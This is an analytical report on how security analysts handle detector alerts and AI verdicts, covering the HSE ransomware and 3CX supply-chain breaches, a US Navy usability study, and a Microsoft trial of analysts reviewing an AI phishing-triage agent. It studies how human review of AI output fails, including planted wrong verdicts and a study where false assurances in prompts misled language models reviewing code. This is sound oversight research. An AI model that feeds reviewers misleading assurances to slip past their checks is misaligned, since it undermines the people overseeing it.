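Two organizations facing the same attacker in the same week did better. Hospital A called in an incident response company, reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts and changed its firewall settings. The Department of Health also brought in outside help and installed endpoint detection software on most of its systems, which blocked the ransomware on the vast majority of them. PwC thought the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption if it had responded similarly. Few breach inquiries have such a comparison, but this one is rough because the organizations differed in more than their response. Hospital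 A already had a suitable security tool, for example, and its antivirus software had deleted malware from several systems. Its success was also incomplete, since the attackers had browsed its files before it shut them out.

HSE managers estimated that the ransomware had encrypted 80% of the IT environment. On the first morning, 31 of Ireland's 54 acute hospitals canceled some services. The attackers released a decryption key on May 20, but the HSE was still restoring its last applications in September.

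The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) gives the HSE's time to detect the attack as 57 days, counted from the first infection to the encryption, compared with an average of 207. The HSE looks quick by this measure only because the average organization is so slow. The measure also leaves out that the antivirus software detected attack tools after 13 days, and that the HSE did not investigate this correct alert in the remaining 44.

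### 3CX, 2023

3CX sells voice and video calling software, which it says 600,000 companies use. In 2023, attackers inserted malicious code into updates of its desktop app, and 3CX signed the updates and sent them to customers. The signature was genuine, but a code signature is cryptographic proof only that a file comes from a particular company and has not changed since the company signed it. It does not show whether the code is safe. BleepingComputer's *Hackers compromise 3CX desktop app in a supply chain attack* (2023) reports that one infected copy was signed on March 3 with the same 3CX certificate as older versions. Mandiant, which 3CX hired to investigate, later found that the attackers had broken into the systems on which 3CX built its software.

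On March 22 the security company SentinelOne began to see a spike in suspicious behavior by the 3CX calling app, according to its statement in IT Supply Chain's *SmoothOperator*. Its alert referred to a "penetration framework or shellcode". Shellcode is a small piece of code that attackers typically insert into a running program. The alert named a kind of behavior, but customers had no obvious way to find out why a calling app would show it.

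Customers began asking about the alerts on 3CX's forum the same day. *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* (Goodin, 2023) uses the forum thread to show that 3CX's support team knew about the alerts for a week. Support staff called the detection a potential false positive. SentinelOne says its software had quarantined the infected installers by default. But according to Fortinet, another security company, many organizations took such detections for false positives and set exceptions so that their security software would ignore the program.

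3CX did check the alerts about its app, though its chief executive, Nick Galea, told CyberScoop that security products flagged calling apps quite frequently and that "we didn't take it that seriously" (*‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*). The company uploaded the app to VirusTotal, a website that runs files through dozens of antivirus engines, and none flagged it. A second test a few days later gave the same result, according to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023). This account is hard to reconcile with Galea's forum post, quoted in ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack*, which said that someone had reported the issue to 3CX on the evening of March 29.

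VirusTotal could not settle whether the 3CX app was malicious, though it is a reasonable first test for a file of unknown origin. Its engines mostly detect files that resemble known malware, whereas SentinelOne's software had flagged what the app did on customers' computers. New malware inside a properly signed program from an established company is about the hardest case for such engines.

3CX may also have tested the wrong file. NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise* reports that the app's main program loaded its malicious code from two accompanying library files, and it is unclear from Galea's statements whether 3CX uploaded those too. Running the app for an hour on a test machine might not have helped either, because the infected versions waited seven days before contacting the attackers' servers, according to CERT NZ's *Supply Chain Attack against 3CXDesktopApp* (2023).

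How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how often an infected app would also pass:

Odds of infection after a clean result = odds before × P(clean result | infected) ÷ P(clean result | harmless)

Suppose 3CX had thought there was a 5% chance that the alerts were right. If the engines pass 99% of harmless apps and 90% of apps with new, properly signed malware, a clean result lowers that chance only to 4.6%. These percentages are invented, but a clean result barely changes the chance whenever the two passing rates are close. Repeating the test adds almost no evidence, because the same engines will probably miss the same thing.

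3CX could have asked SentinelOne what the app had done to trigger the alert. It could also have compared the library files in the update with clean copies, which it was better placed to do than any customer. Both checks would have taken longer than an upload. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* describes how Palo Alto's researchers took almost a day to work out why the company's software had blocked the update, even with the detector's logs. The article is marketing, but this detail doesn't flatter the product. A customer's analyst with ten minutes for each alert had little chance of working out the cause.

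On March 29 several security companies published warnings. CrowdStrike had found that an encryption key in the malicious code matched one from a March 7 attack that CrowdStrike attributed to a group linked to North Korea. No customer could have made that connection from an alert on a single laptop. Galea said 3CX understood the extent of the breach only after CrowdStrike gave it full details.

### What would have helped

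The detectors were right in all three cases, so these were not failures of people who approved whatever a machine told them. Target and 3CX are closer to disuse. But excessive trust in automation also contributed. 3CX dismissed one detector's verdict because VirusTotal's engines disagreed with it, and Hospital C's provider assumed that the antivirus software had removed the threat. Telling staff to be more or less skeptical of machines would not have helped them much, because they needed to know what each machine had tested.

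At Target, one team passed the alert to another and nobody did anything about the server. More analysts might have helped, as might a rule that the team raising an alert must keep asking about it until someone records a reason for closing it. At the HSE, nobody investigated the March 31 detection, and the team learned of the May 7 detections only when the provider wrote. Someone watching the antivirus alerts could have given the team days or even weeks more to respond. But extra time might not have been enough, because the team treated the alerts it did answer as faults in particular machines, to be fixed by scanning or restarting them. A rule requiring an outside investigation whenever an attack tool is found on more than one server could have made up for some of the missing expertise. 3CX tried to find out whether the alert was true, but chose a test that an infected app was likely to pass.

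To assess a check before the outcome of a case is known, an analyst can ask what result they would expect if the alert were true. If they would expect the same result from a false alarm, the check is no reason to close the alert. The VirusTotal check did badly by this standard, and restarting a server does worse, since the server will come back up whether or not an intruder still has access to the network.

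The three cases seem to favor letting detectors act on their own. Target had turned off automatic deletion, the HSE had set its antivirus software to monitor its servers but not block anything, and 3CX's customers reversed a quarantine that had worked. In each case, the software would probably have done better, at least for a while, without a human decision. This resembles the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, in which reviewers who can only reject alerts reduce the number of attacks a system stops.

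This does not support a general rule, though. Euro Security's *Backdoor in 3CX VoIP software* notes that Microsoft Defender flagged many harmless links to the video service Zoom as malicious in the same week as the 3CX attack. A company that let its software block whatever it flagged would have been protected from the 3CX app but might have lost its video meetings. Both alerts concerned trusted communication software, and an analyst would have had good reason to doubt either one.

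### Hindsight and the missing alerts

Breach investigators work back from the damage to the alert, so they know which alert was true. The staff saw that alert without knowing what would follow, at a time when most alerts were false alarms or had harmless causes.

To judge whether a decision was reasonable, we would need to know how many similar alerts the staff had closed for the same reason, and how many of those turned out to be harmless. These numbers are missing in all three cases. The Senate report does not give them for Target. At the HSE, the ransomware encrypted the server that collected antivirus alerts and the HSE could not recover it, so PwC could not tell exactly which detections had reached the central console. Galea said false alarms about calling apps were frequent but did not say how frequent.

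Suppose 3CX had checked 500 earlier alerts with VirusTotal, closed them all, and been right every time. After the attack, its method would still have been right in 500 cases out of 501, or 99.8%, but it would have missed the only real attack. 3CX's staff could not have estimated how often the check fails when an attack is real, because before March 2023 they could have seen only the perfect record. Investigators who look only at the miss can't estimate it either.

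Judgments made in hindsight also tend to become more definite as others repeat them. The Senate staff wrote that Target "appears to have failed to respond" to several warnings. In the Reuters report on their findings, Chiacu referred to warnings "the company ignored". That wording rules out Target's own account, which was that its analysts looked at the alerts and reached the wrong conclusion.

Some criticism is still fair, because it depends only on what people could have known at the time. The case against the HSE is the strongest. Its provider wrote twice, the alerts were for a tool that ransomware groups commonly use, the number of affected machines was growing, and a hospital with separate security staff had independently traced suspicious activity to HSE servers. A false alarm in the antivirus software would not explain the hospital's report. At Target, two products from different companies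 had flagged the same server within days of each other. That is also good evidence, but it would have helped only if someone had seen both alerts together, and the Senate report does not establish that anyone did.

Many customers reported the same alert at once, but this is weaker evidence against 3CX than it now seems. A faulty detection rule from a security company would also produce many reports at once, because it misfires for everyone who has installed the program. The number of reports was a reason to investigate quickly, but 3CX could not tell from it whether the alert was a false alarm.

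Breach inquiries also leave out most of the attacks that people stop. We know how Hospital A and the Department of Health responded only because PwC was investigating the Irish health service's failure. Target's analysts may have stopped other intrusions that year, but a Senate committee would not have written about those.

3CX has since opened a forum section for *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, where it promises that staff will monitor customers' reports and raise them with the security vendor whose software produced the alert. This is a better check than VirusTotal, since the vendor can find out what triggered its detector. But in *False positive EDR System Alert*, an undated thread on the 3CX forum, staff marked another alert as a false positive because they had received no further updates and no similar reports. They told the customer to keep asking ESET, the maker of the antivirus software,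 why it had flagged the app. One customer's silence is hardly evidence that an app is safe, though staff may well have been right about this alert. Nobody is likely to recheck it unless a breach follows.

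## Scores without reasons: US Navy analysts and two machine-learning tools

3CX's support staff knew that a detector had flagged their app, but not why. Analysts who use machine-learning tools are often in the same position. For *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools* (2020), Oesch, Bridges and colleagues watched six of them at work. Earlier researchers had relied mainly on interviews and surveys. Most of the research team worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research center. The US Navy sent the six analysts from its own SOCs and paid for time on the National Cyber Range in Florida, a test network with no connection to the outside world.

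### Two tools and a staged attack

The test network had about 1,000 addresses, and software imitated employees reading email and browsing websites. The researchers connected two tools to it. One was a commercial malware detector that they could not name because of a confidentiality agreement. It extracts files from network traffic and classifies them as benign or malicious without running them. The other was Situ, a US government tool that scores network traffic by how unusual it is. A high Situ score doesn't mean an event is malicious, so the analyst has to decide which events to investigate. Three of the study's eight authors had co-written a 2018 paper describing Situ.

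The analysts spent 75 minutes with each tool while a team attacked the network. The attackers first planted a version of Cobalt Strike on one machine, as if an employee had opened a malicious attachment. They then scanned ports, downloaded more malware, stole an administrator's credentials, used them to take over another machine and copied data out. They repeated the attack for the second tool with different addresses and files. The analysts had time beforehand to practice and ask questions. During the attacks, they thought aloud while a researcher took notes, and they recorded anything they considered significant. They filled in a questionnaire after each session and met for a group discussion the next day.

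### How the analysts read the scores

The malware detector gave each file a score from 1 (benign) to 10 (malicious), along with a confidence level that was always 100%. One analyst, identified in the paper as A4, asked, "Why trust this score?" The question was sensible, because a confidence level that never changes can't be used to tell reliable verdicts from doubtful ones, and 100% is too high for any detector that sometimes errs. But A4 didn't know how the tool calculated the figure, and so couldn't tell whether the fault was in the classifier or only in the display. A4 also thought the scores seemed accurate, and wanted to know why the tool rated a file as malicious. Ignoring the tool at this point would have been disuse, but the paper doesn't report that A4 did so.

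The analysts had more trouble with Situ. The researchers had explained how it calculated its scores, but in the group discussion only A2 claimed to understand. Others had worked out their own methods. A4 concentrated on events above a chosen score but dismissed any that involved little data. A port scan sends very little data, so this rule could easily discard part of the attack. A5 checked which of Situ's models had contributed most to a score, but relied mainly on which addresses were communicating. A6 understood that the scores should help to reconstruct the steps of an attack, but didn't know how to choose which unusual events to investigate.

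Oesch and colleagues call this misuse, meaning any wrong use of the tool, whereas Parasuraman and Riley used the word only for over-reliance. A4's rule could produce both over-reliance and neglect, because it treated large, unusual transfers as attacks and ignored small ones however high they scored. Oesch and colleagues found that analysts confused unusual activity with malicious activity, could not match scores to an attacker's actions, and did not know which events to look at first. Sommer and Paxson had described the first problem ten years earlier as part of the semantic gap.

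Besides misunderstanding the scores, the analysts struggled with the tools' interfaces. A2 said they "fought the GUI the entire hour" with the malware detector, whose pages looked alike and overlapped in content. Situ displayed its search filters only in the web address, so analysts had to start the search again to change one. These faults may have caused some of the analysts' mistakes.

### Results and experience

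The researchers counted a conclusion as false when an analyst reported benign activity as malicious. They published each analyst's number of correct conclusions and percentage of false ones. The numbers of false conclusions below are calculated from those figures. A6's published rate with the malware detector, 33%, does not correspond to a whole number of false conclusions.

| Analyst | Experience | Situ: correct | Situ: false | Malware detector: correct | Malware detector: false |
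|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 months | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A2 | 3 years | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A3 | 1 year | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| A4 | 1 year | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| A5 | 8 years | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| A6 | 5 years | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 or 3 |

With Situ, 20 of the 35 conclusions were false. A2, the only analyst who claimed to understand the scores, had the most correct conclusions and the lowest share of false ones. A4 did worst on both measures. This fits the researchers' explanation but is weak evidence for it, since even three of A2's seven conclusions were false.

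About three in ten conclusions were false with the malware detector. The detector labeled malicious files itself, so an analyst could avoid false conclusions by repeating its labels and inferring nothing else about the attack. This rate therefore doesn't make it the better tool. By this rate alone, A1, who made one correct finding, would look as good as A5, who made four.

None of these figures measures how often analysts caught the tools' errors. Situ doesn't classify events as malicious, so the false conclusions were the analysts' own inferences from its scores. The researchers don't report how often the malware detector was wrong, so readers can't calculate how many of its errors the analysts noticed.

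The researchers expected analysts with more experience and education to do better, and were surprised to find no correlation. With Situ, A1 did as well after two months in the job as A6 did after five years. But six people are too few to show that experience doesn't matter. Calculated from the table, the correlation between years of experience and correct conclusions is about 0.07 for Situ and 0.57 for the malware detector, where 1 is a perfect match. With a sample of six, even a correlation of 0.8 would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also suggest that some people are suited to certain tools, but one session with each tool is too little to separate aptitude from luck.

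The usability ratings were also unstable. On a 100-point scale where 68 is average, Situ's mean score was 65 and the malware detector's was 57, but individual scores ranged from 35 to 82.5 for Situ and from 22.5 to 90 for the malware detector. A different six analysts could easily have reversed the order. The researchers nevertheless concluded that more participants would not change much, because each mean stayed similar when they recalculated it six times, leaving out a different analyst each time. The individual scores given here are worked out from those recalculated means.

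The analysts still wanted both tools. Asked in the questionnaire whether they would use them at work, they gave only positive comments on Situ, and about 11 in 12 comments on the malware detector were positive. A manager who asked only whether analysts liked Situ would not have learned that more than half of their conclusions were false.

### What practitioners do with learned detectors

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023). The interviews covered a wider range of workplaces, but the researchers did not observe anyone using a tool. Only two participants had the title of analyst. Seven were managers, and the rest were engineers, developers, researchers and a penetration tester.

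Fourteen participants had used or designed machine-learning tools, and ten combined them with written rules. One researcher said rules could cover more than 90% of detection, leaving learned models to find patterns that people can't see. Several participants thought a learned model should never work alone. Participants cared most about false alarms, and one manager said customers would "immediately throw it out" if a tool produced too many. They tolerated missed attacks more, partly because another tool might catch them. Customers also notice every false alarm but may never learn of a missed attack, so their complaints don't reliably show how well a detector works.

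The same manager compared machine learning to a car's "check engine light", which shows that something is wrong but not what. Written rules could be obscure too. When one fired, he said, people would look for whoever had written it and ask what it meant.

Mink and colleagues asked about four kinds of explanation: the features behind a verdict, a confidence score, similar past cases, and the history of the file or address. Between 14 and 16 of the 18 participants thought each would help. Ten wanted explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted them to understand the attack, though nobody thought a confidence score would help with that. Some worried that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack. Most of these opinions were based on examples, since only three to seven participants had encountered any given kind at work.

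One manager suggested a policy of investigating by hand every verdict with less than 70% confidence. This would save time if the confidence scores were reliable, but it would let a tool's own scores determine which of its verdicts a person checked. The Navy study's malware detector was always 100% confident, so none of its verdicts would be investigated by hand.

### Accepting, ignoring or redoing the work

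An analyst who can't interpret a score can accept it, ignore it, or investigate the event independently. Accepting it adds no check, and ignoring it discards whatever the detector got right. Only an investigation can show that a particular score is wrong.

Accepting a score can still be reasonable. If a SOC has found that 99 out of 100 files scoring 10 are malicious, its analysts have good reason to block the next one without knowing how the model works. But an analyst who approves that verdict is relying on the earlier test, and will wrongly block about one file in 100.

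Analysts can also investigate an event without understanding the model, as long as they have evidence about the event. An entry in the asset database was enough to settle the port scan case. An explanation of the score can save time by suggesting where to look, which is probably why A4 wanted one.

A manager told Mink and colleagues, "I don't know anyone who doesn't investigate before reacting." If this is generally true, opaque scores take up analysts' time but don't lead them to act on wrong verdicts. But it covers only the alerts that analysts react to. An analyst who trusts a low score and closes the alert never reacts, and the SOC can miss an attack as a result. The statement is also a manager's impression of other people's work.

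### Evidence from 2026

The Navy study shows that working analysts can misread a score even after someone has explained it to them. Neither the study nor interviews can establish how common this is, or whether it lasts beyond a first encounter with a tool.

Later studies report the same complaint. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organizations about large language models. Several described the models as black boxes, and one engineer who used them daily admitted to not fully understanding them. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) quotes an analyst who wanted to see "the pathway" an AI assistant had taken to its conclusion, much as A4 had wanted reasons for a malware score.

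By the time Thurner and colleagues interviewed practitioners, however, the main fear had become relying too much on the model and missing a real attack. A majority wanted models to err toward false alarms, and a few admitted that they did not always check the output. One SOC manager expected people to skip a review because the tool had worked well so far, then keep skipping reviews until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing. The interviewers had presented over-reliance as one of five risks to rate, which may have made it seem more important. Still, people who skip checks have a reason not to say so, and these admissions cast doubt on the claim that everyone investigates.

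In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, two-thirds of practitioners said that AI guidance had misled them at least once in the past year, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*. The survey covers only errors that somebody discovered, so it doesn't measure how many went unnoticed.

Longer use may reduce mistrust. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two doctoral students who spent six months in a company's SOC building language-model tools with its staff. The staff were skeptical at first but became regular users. This suggests that some of the distrust in the Navy study might have faded with practice and a better interface, but regular use isn't evidence that people check a tool's output. The paper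 also cites a study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues in which analysts made little use of a tool that explained its output, and were no more accurate with it.

An experiment with drone networks comes closer to measuring what people do with a verdict that has no explanation. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people to judge 20 alerts, and gave a third of them only the detector's verdict. The verdict was right for 14 alerts and wrong for six, and the researchers chose the alerts so that the detector's confidence didn't indicate which verdicts were wrong. The group without explanations judged 62% of the alerts correctly, compared with the 70% they would have reached by accepting every verdict.

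This group agreed with the detector 74% of the time. If each decision was a choice between two verdicts, they corrected about 30% of the detector's wrong verdicts and overturned about 24% of its right ones. Participants who received explanations were more accurate overall, but more likely to give up a correct first judgment when the detector was wrong. All the participants had some experience with AI, but they were not SOC analysts. SOC analysts might have found more of the errors by examining the traffic themselves.

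## A randomized trial of analysts reviewing an AI agent's verdicts on email

In 2025, Microsoft ran a test closer to daily SOC work, using phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware. Employees of large companies report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, and most are harmless. Microsoft makes an AI agent that sorts these reports. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports how well security analysts judged such emails with and without the agent. Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was testing its own product. But every analyst's queue contained a known number of wrong verdicts, so we can calculate a catch rate.

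### Twenty-five emails and two planted errors

The 167 analysts came from outside Microsoft. Each reviewed 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported, and marked each one as malicious or not. They could open the email's text, safe copies of its attachments and screenshots of the pages its links led to. They could not change an answer later or escalate a doubtful email.

Bono assigned the analysts to three groups at random. The 52 in the control group saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. The 56 in the informed group saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short explanation. The emails the agent had labeled malicious came first in their queue. Bono also told them that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of its "harmless" ones were right. The other 59 analysts got the emails in the same sorted order but did not know an AI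 system had sorted them.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono had to plant some. To make a false "harmless" verdict, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email and attached an explanation the agent had written for a similar harmless one. A phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365, for example, came with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Every queue contained one false "harmless" verdict and one false "malicious" verdict. The agent was right about the other 23 emails in each queue, of which four were malicious and 19 harmless.

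An agent with this record has 80% precision (the share of flagged emails that are malicious) and 80% recall (the share of malicious emails that it flags). According to Bono, Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples were similar. The perfect record on the collection is weak evidence by comparison, because only 11 of the 93 emails were malicious. An agent that misses one malicious email in five would still catch all 11 about 9% of the time.

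Analysts who made an honest effort earned between $35 and $85, depending on how they ranked for speed and accuracy combined, while those who submitted careless work received only $15. A correct answer was worth four points for a malicious email and one for a harmless email. An analyst who copied all 25 of the agent's verdicts would have scored 35 of the 40 points in very little time. The published error rates imply an average of about 33 points for the informed group and 29 for the control group. Even with the lower payment for careless work, the rules gave everyone in the informed group a reason to accept the agent's verdicts.

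Bono excluded 13 responses that scored below 40%, which is worse than guessing, and reports that this did not change the overall findings. Three of the 13 came from the informed group. The rule could not have excluded analysts who copied the agent, since they would have been right on 23 of the 25 emails. Because it removed the weakest performers, the results probably describe a slightly better set of analysts than the full group Microsoft recruited.

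### When the agent called a malicious email harmless

The control group never saw a verdict, but its judgments of the same kinds of email show how hard those emails were to judge. The p-value in the last column is the probability of a gap at least this large if seeing the verdict made no difference.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's mistake | Informed group | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
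| Wrongly "harmless" | Passes a malicious email | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |
| Wrongly "malicious" | Flags a harmless email | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Rightly "harmless" | Flags a harmless email | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
| Rightly "malicious" | Passes a malicious email | 12% | 18% | 0.367 |

When the agent wrongly called an email harmless, analysts who saw that verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, analysts who saw the verdict did only slightly worse than the control group, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

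The informed group caught 54% of the wrong "harmless" verdicts and 46% of the wrong "malicious" ones, but these rates aren't directly comparable because the emails differed in difficulty. The control group got 83% of the emails wrongly labeled "harmless" right, so those verdicts misled many people who could have spotted the attack on their own. The emails wrongly labeled "malicious" were hard for everyone, and the control group flagged almost half of them without any prompting.

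With only one planted error of each kind per analyst, the trial is stronger evidence that wrong "harmless" verdicts mislead people than that wrong "malicious" verdicts don't. The 29-point gap for wrong "harmless" verdicts has a rough 95% confidence interval of 12 to 46 points. The 6-point gap for wrong "malicious" verdicts has an interval of −13 to 25, so those verdicts could have had a substantial effect that the trial was too small to detect. If we treat the two gaps as independent, the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

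The order of the emails may explain part of the 29 points. In the informed group, the malicious email with the false "harmless" verdict always appeared after the fifth position, among 19 harmless ones. By then analysts may have been tired or have stopped expecting attacks. Results from the analysts who had the sorted queue without the verdicts could settle this, but Bono breaks down errors by verdict only for the informed and control groups. Differences in experience probably matter less. Analysts with under a year in the job found eight or nine percentage points more of the malicious emails than the others, perhaps because they triage phishing reports more often. The informed group had fewer of these newer analysts, but that would account for only about one point.

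Some of the deference was also reasonable. On the emails the agent called harmless, the informed group made about a third fewer catches than the control group, but 60% fewer false alarms. Both would have fallen by the same proportion if some analysts had simply copied the agent and the rest had ignored it. The difference suggests that analysts wanted stronger evidence before contradicting the agent, which is reasonable if they know that 95% of such verdicts are right. On those 20 emails, the informed group was right about 84% of the time and the control group 66%, but the informed group made more of the mistakes that let an attacker in.

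Language models seem to have a similar weakness when they review another tool's output. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked 11 language model configurations whether pieces of code had security flaws. Some of the code came with either a false assurance that a missing safety check was present or a false alarm that an existing check was missing. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. Models that received a false alarm searched for the check and found it, whereas an assurance gave them no reason to search.

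The agent's explanations in the Microsoft trial differ in much the same way. One "malicious" explanation describes a fake DocuSign notice whose link leads to the wrong domain, which an analyst can check by opening the screenshot. A "harmless" explanation mostly reports that the agent found no suspicious requests or attachments, so an analyst has to search the whole email again to check it.

### Whether analysts rubber-stamped the agent

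Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. The informed group was not significantly more likely than the control group to accept these verdicts, whether right or wrong, and spent 53% more time on malicious emails. Analysts who accepted verdicts without reading the emails would not have needed the extra time. Informed analysts also rejected 46% of the false "malicious" verdicts.

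Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts overturned 54% of the wrong "harmless" ones, even though the trial paid them to work quickly, so "rubber-stamping" would be too strong a word. But they were a much weaker safeguard than the analysts who worked without seeing the verdicts and caught 83% of such errors.

Analysts can also check conscientiously without improving the result. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, close to the share in Microsoft's collection. An agent with 80% precision and recall flags 120 emails, 96 of them correctly. If analysts review the flagged emails and err as often as the informed group did, they correct about 11 of the 24 false alarms but dismiss about 12 of the 96 real attacks. The share of correct verdicts hardly changes, and if missing an attack is worse than raising a false alarm, the review does net harm.

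The same thing happened, more clearly, with the agent's real output on the Microsoft collection. The agent had flagged every malicious email, but the informed analysts would have confirmed only 88% of them. Reviewers who could only reject the agent's warnings lowered detection, as in the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues. Review can still be worthwhile in practice, because a false alarm about an executive's contract might be expensive. But the time analysts spend and their willingness to disagree with the agent don't by themselves show that they add anything.

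### Closing "harmless" verdicts unread

Microsoft's product closes the emails that it judges harmless, so analysts never see them. In the trial, informed analysts read them anyway, so Bono could calculate the gains and losses from closing them unread. Bono concluded that people add little by reading these emails, because they mostly agree with the agent.

Of the 1,000 emails in the example, the agent passes 880 as harmless, and 24 of those are malicious. These are the results if nobody reads the 880, if analysts read them with the agent's verdict, and if analysts read them without it.

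| | Nobody reads them | Informed analysts read them | Unaided analysts read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails caught, of 24 | 0 | 13 | 20 |
| Harmless emails flagged, of 856 | 0 | 120 | 300 |
| Hours of reading | 0 | 26 | 35 |

The hours depend on a correction to the paper's timing table. The table lists the informed group's times as 2.8 seconds for a malicious email, 1.8 seconds for a harmless one and 50.5 seconds per email for the full set, which cannot all be true. The figures are consistent if the unit is minutes and 50.5 is the time for a full queue, since five malicious and 20 harmless emails would then take 50 minutes. Using 50.5 seconds as the time per email would give a total of only about 12 hours for 880 emails.

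Bono argues that reading the emails takes a lot of time, and it produces mostly false alarms. Informed analysts would flag about nine harmless emails for each malicious one they caught, and unaided analysts would flag 15. Bono estimates that the agent lets analysts find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and that about 83% of this gain comes from not having to read the emails the agent marks as harmless. An understaffed SOC could spend those 26 hours on alerts that are more likely to be real.

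Frequent agreement between analysts and the agent doesn't show that reading adds little protection, since even a perfect reviewer would agree with the agent on 856 of the 880 emails. In the example, closing the emails unread leaves detection at 70% of the malicious emails, while having informed analysts read them raises it to about 81%. Bono treats analysts' deference to the agent as a reason to remove the reviewers, but it is also a reason to hide the agent's verdict from them.

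The productivity figure isn't conclusive either. The 6.5 is calculated for an agent that makes no mistakes. With 80% precision and recall, and 20% of the emails malicious, the figure is 3.1. More importantly, the formula for true positives per minute includes the agent's precision but not its recall. An agent that flagged ten obvious phishing emails and missed the other 110 would score as well as one that flagged all 120, provided analysts judged the flagged emails equally fast and accurately.

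Bono tested for lost protection by asking whether detection would stay within a narrow band of fully manual review, such as three percentage points. With the 80% agent, detection was 70% if analysts skipped the "harmless" emails, compared with 79% in the control group. Adjusting for experience reduced the gap to four points (p = 0.497). Bono takes this to suggest that skipping those emails doesn't reduce protection. But a nonsignificant difference doesn't show that two methods are equally good. A rough 95% interval calculated from the published figures runs from 16 points worse to 8 points better, which is far too wide to show that detection stays within three points of manual review.

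Whether a SOC should read the 880 emails depends on what a missed attack costs. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard rule for this. An analyst should escalate an alert if the probability that it is real is at least

C(false alarm) ÷ [C(false alarm) + C(missed attack)]

where C is the cost of each mistake. In their simulation, a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, so the threshold is about 9%. Among the 133 passed emails that informed analysts flag in the example, just under 10% are malicious. They barely clear the threshold, even before we count the time spent reading. Among the 320 that unaided analysts flag, about 6% are malicious, so missing an attack would have to cost at least 15 times as much as a false alarm.

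Ten to one may be too low for phishing, though. If dealing with a false alarm takes ten minutes, a missed attack counts as much as 100 minutes of work at that ratio. Informed analysts would spend about three and a half hours on reading and false alarms for each malicious email they caught. Suppose one missed email in 100 led to a break-in that took 1,000 hours to clean up. Each missed email would then lead to ten hours of cleanup on average, so reading would be worthwhile, but it would not be if only one in 1,000 led to such a break-in. The trial did not estimate this risk. It may be low, because at least one employee was suspicious enough to report each email, but a SOC that tells that employee the email is harmless could remove that suspicion.

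A SOC could also have analysts read only some of the emails, such as 100 of the 880 each week, without seeing the agent's verdict. This would take about four hours a week and catch only two or three attacks, but after several months the SOC could roughly estimate how many attacks the agent was missing.

Another option is a second automated check. Liu and Gao found that instructions in the prompt did not reliably make language models less trusting. Checking each note against the code in a separate step and showing the model which notes had failed raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant. The same method may not work for email, but testing it on the emails that nobody reads would take few resources.

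### Other experiments on over-reliance

Several other experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare people working with and without AI on security tasks, but few can show whether people catch the AI's errors. In what seems to be the largest, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry organization, randomly assigned 148 people with SOC or incident response experience to investigate two alerts either by hand or with an AI tool from Dropzone AI. Dropzone is a corporate member of the alliance and supported the project, though the alliance says the company had no influence on the project's content. People with the tool finished one alert 45% faster and the other 61% faster.

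The press release also claims that analysts using the tool were 22% and 29% more accurate. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy of 97% with the tool and 86% without it for the first alert, and 85% and 81% for the second, which are relative gains of about 13% and 5%. The two accounts may be using different scores. Neither mentions a case in which the tool was wrong. Virtualization Review quotes the report as saying that the study covered alerts where people were needed "to validate a malicious finding". The article treats the participants' steady confidence as a sign that they did not rely too much on the tool, but if the tool is right, people reach the same answer whether they copy it or check it.

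Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, report more automation bias with language models, especially among less resilient people. The toolmaker Hilti funded the work. Of the 21 master's students who took part, 11 worked unaided and ten used any language model they liked. The students with a model generally did better. Their clearest gain was on a legitimate email, which 88% of them recognized, compared with 18% of the unaided students. The students with a model did worse on some hard questions about matching defenses to threats. The researchers attribute this partly to over-reliance, but they planted no errors, so a student who gave a wrong answer might have copied it from the model or thought of it independently.

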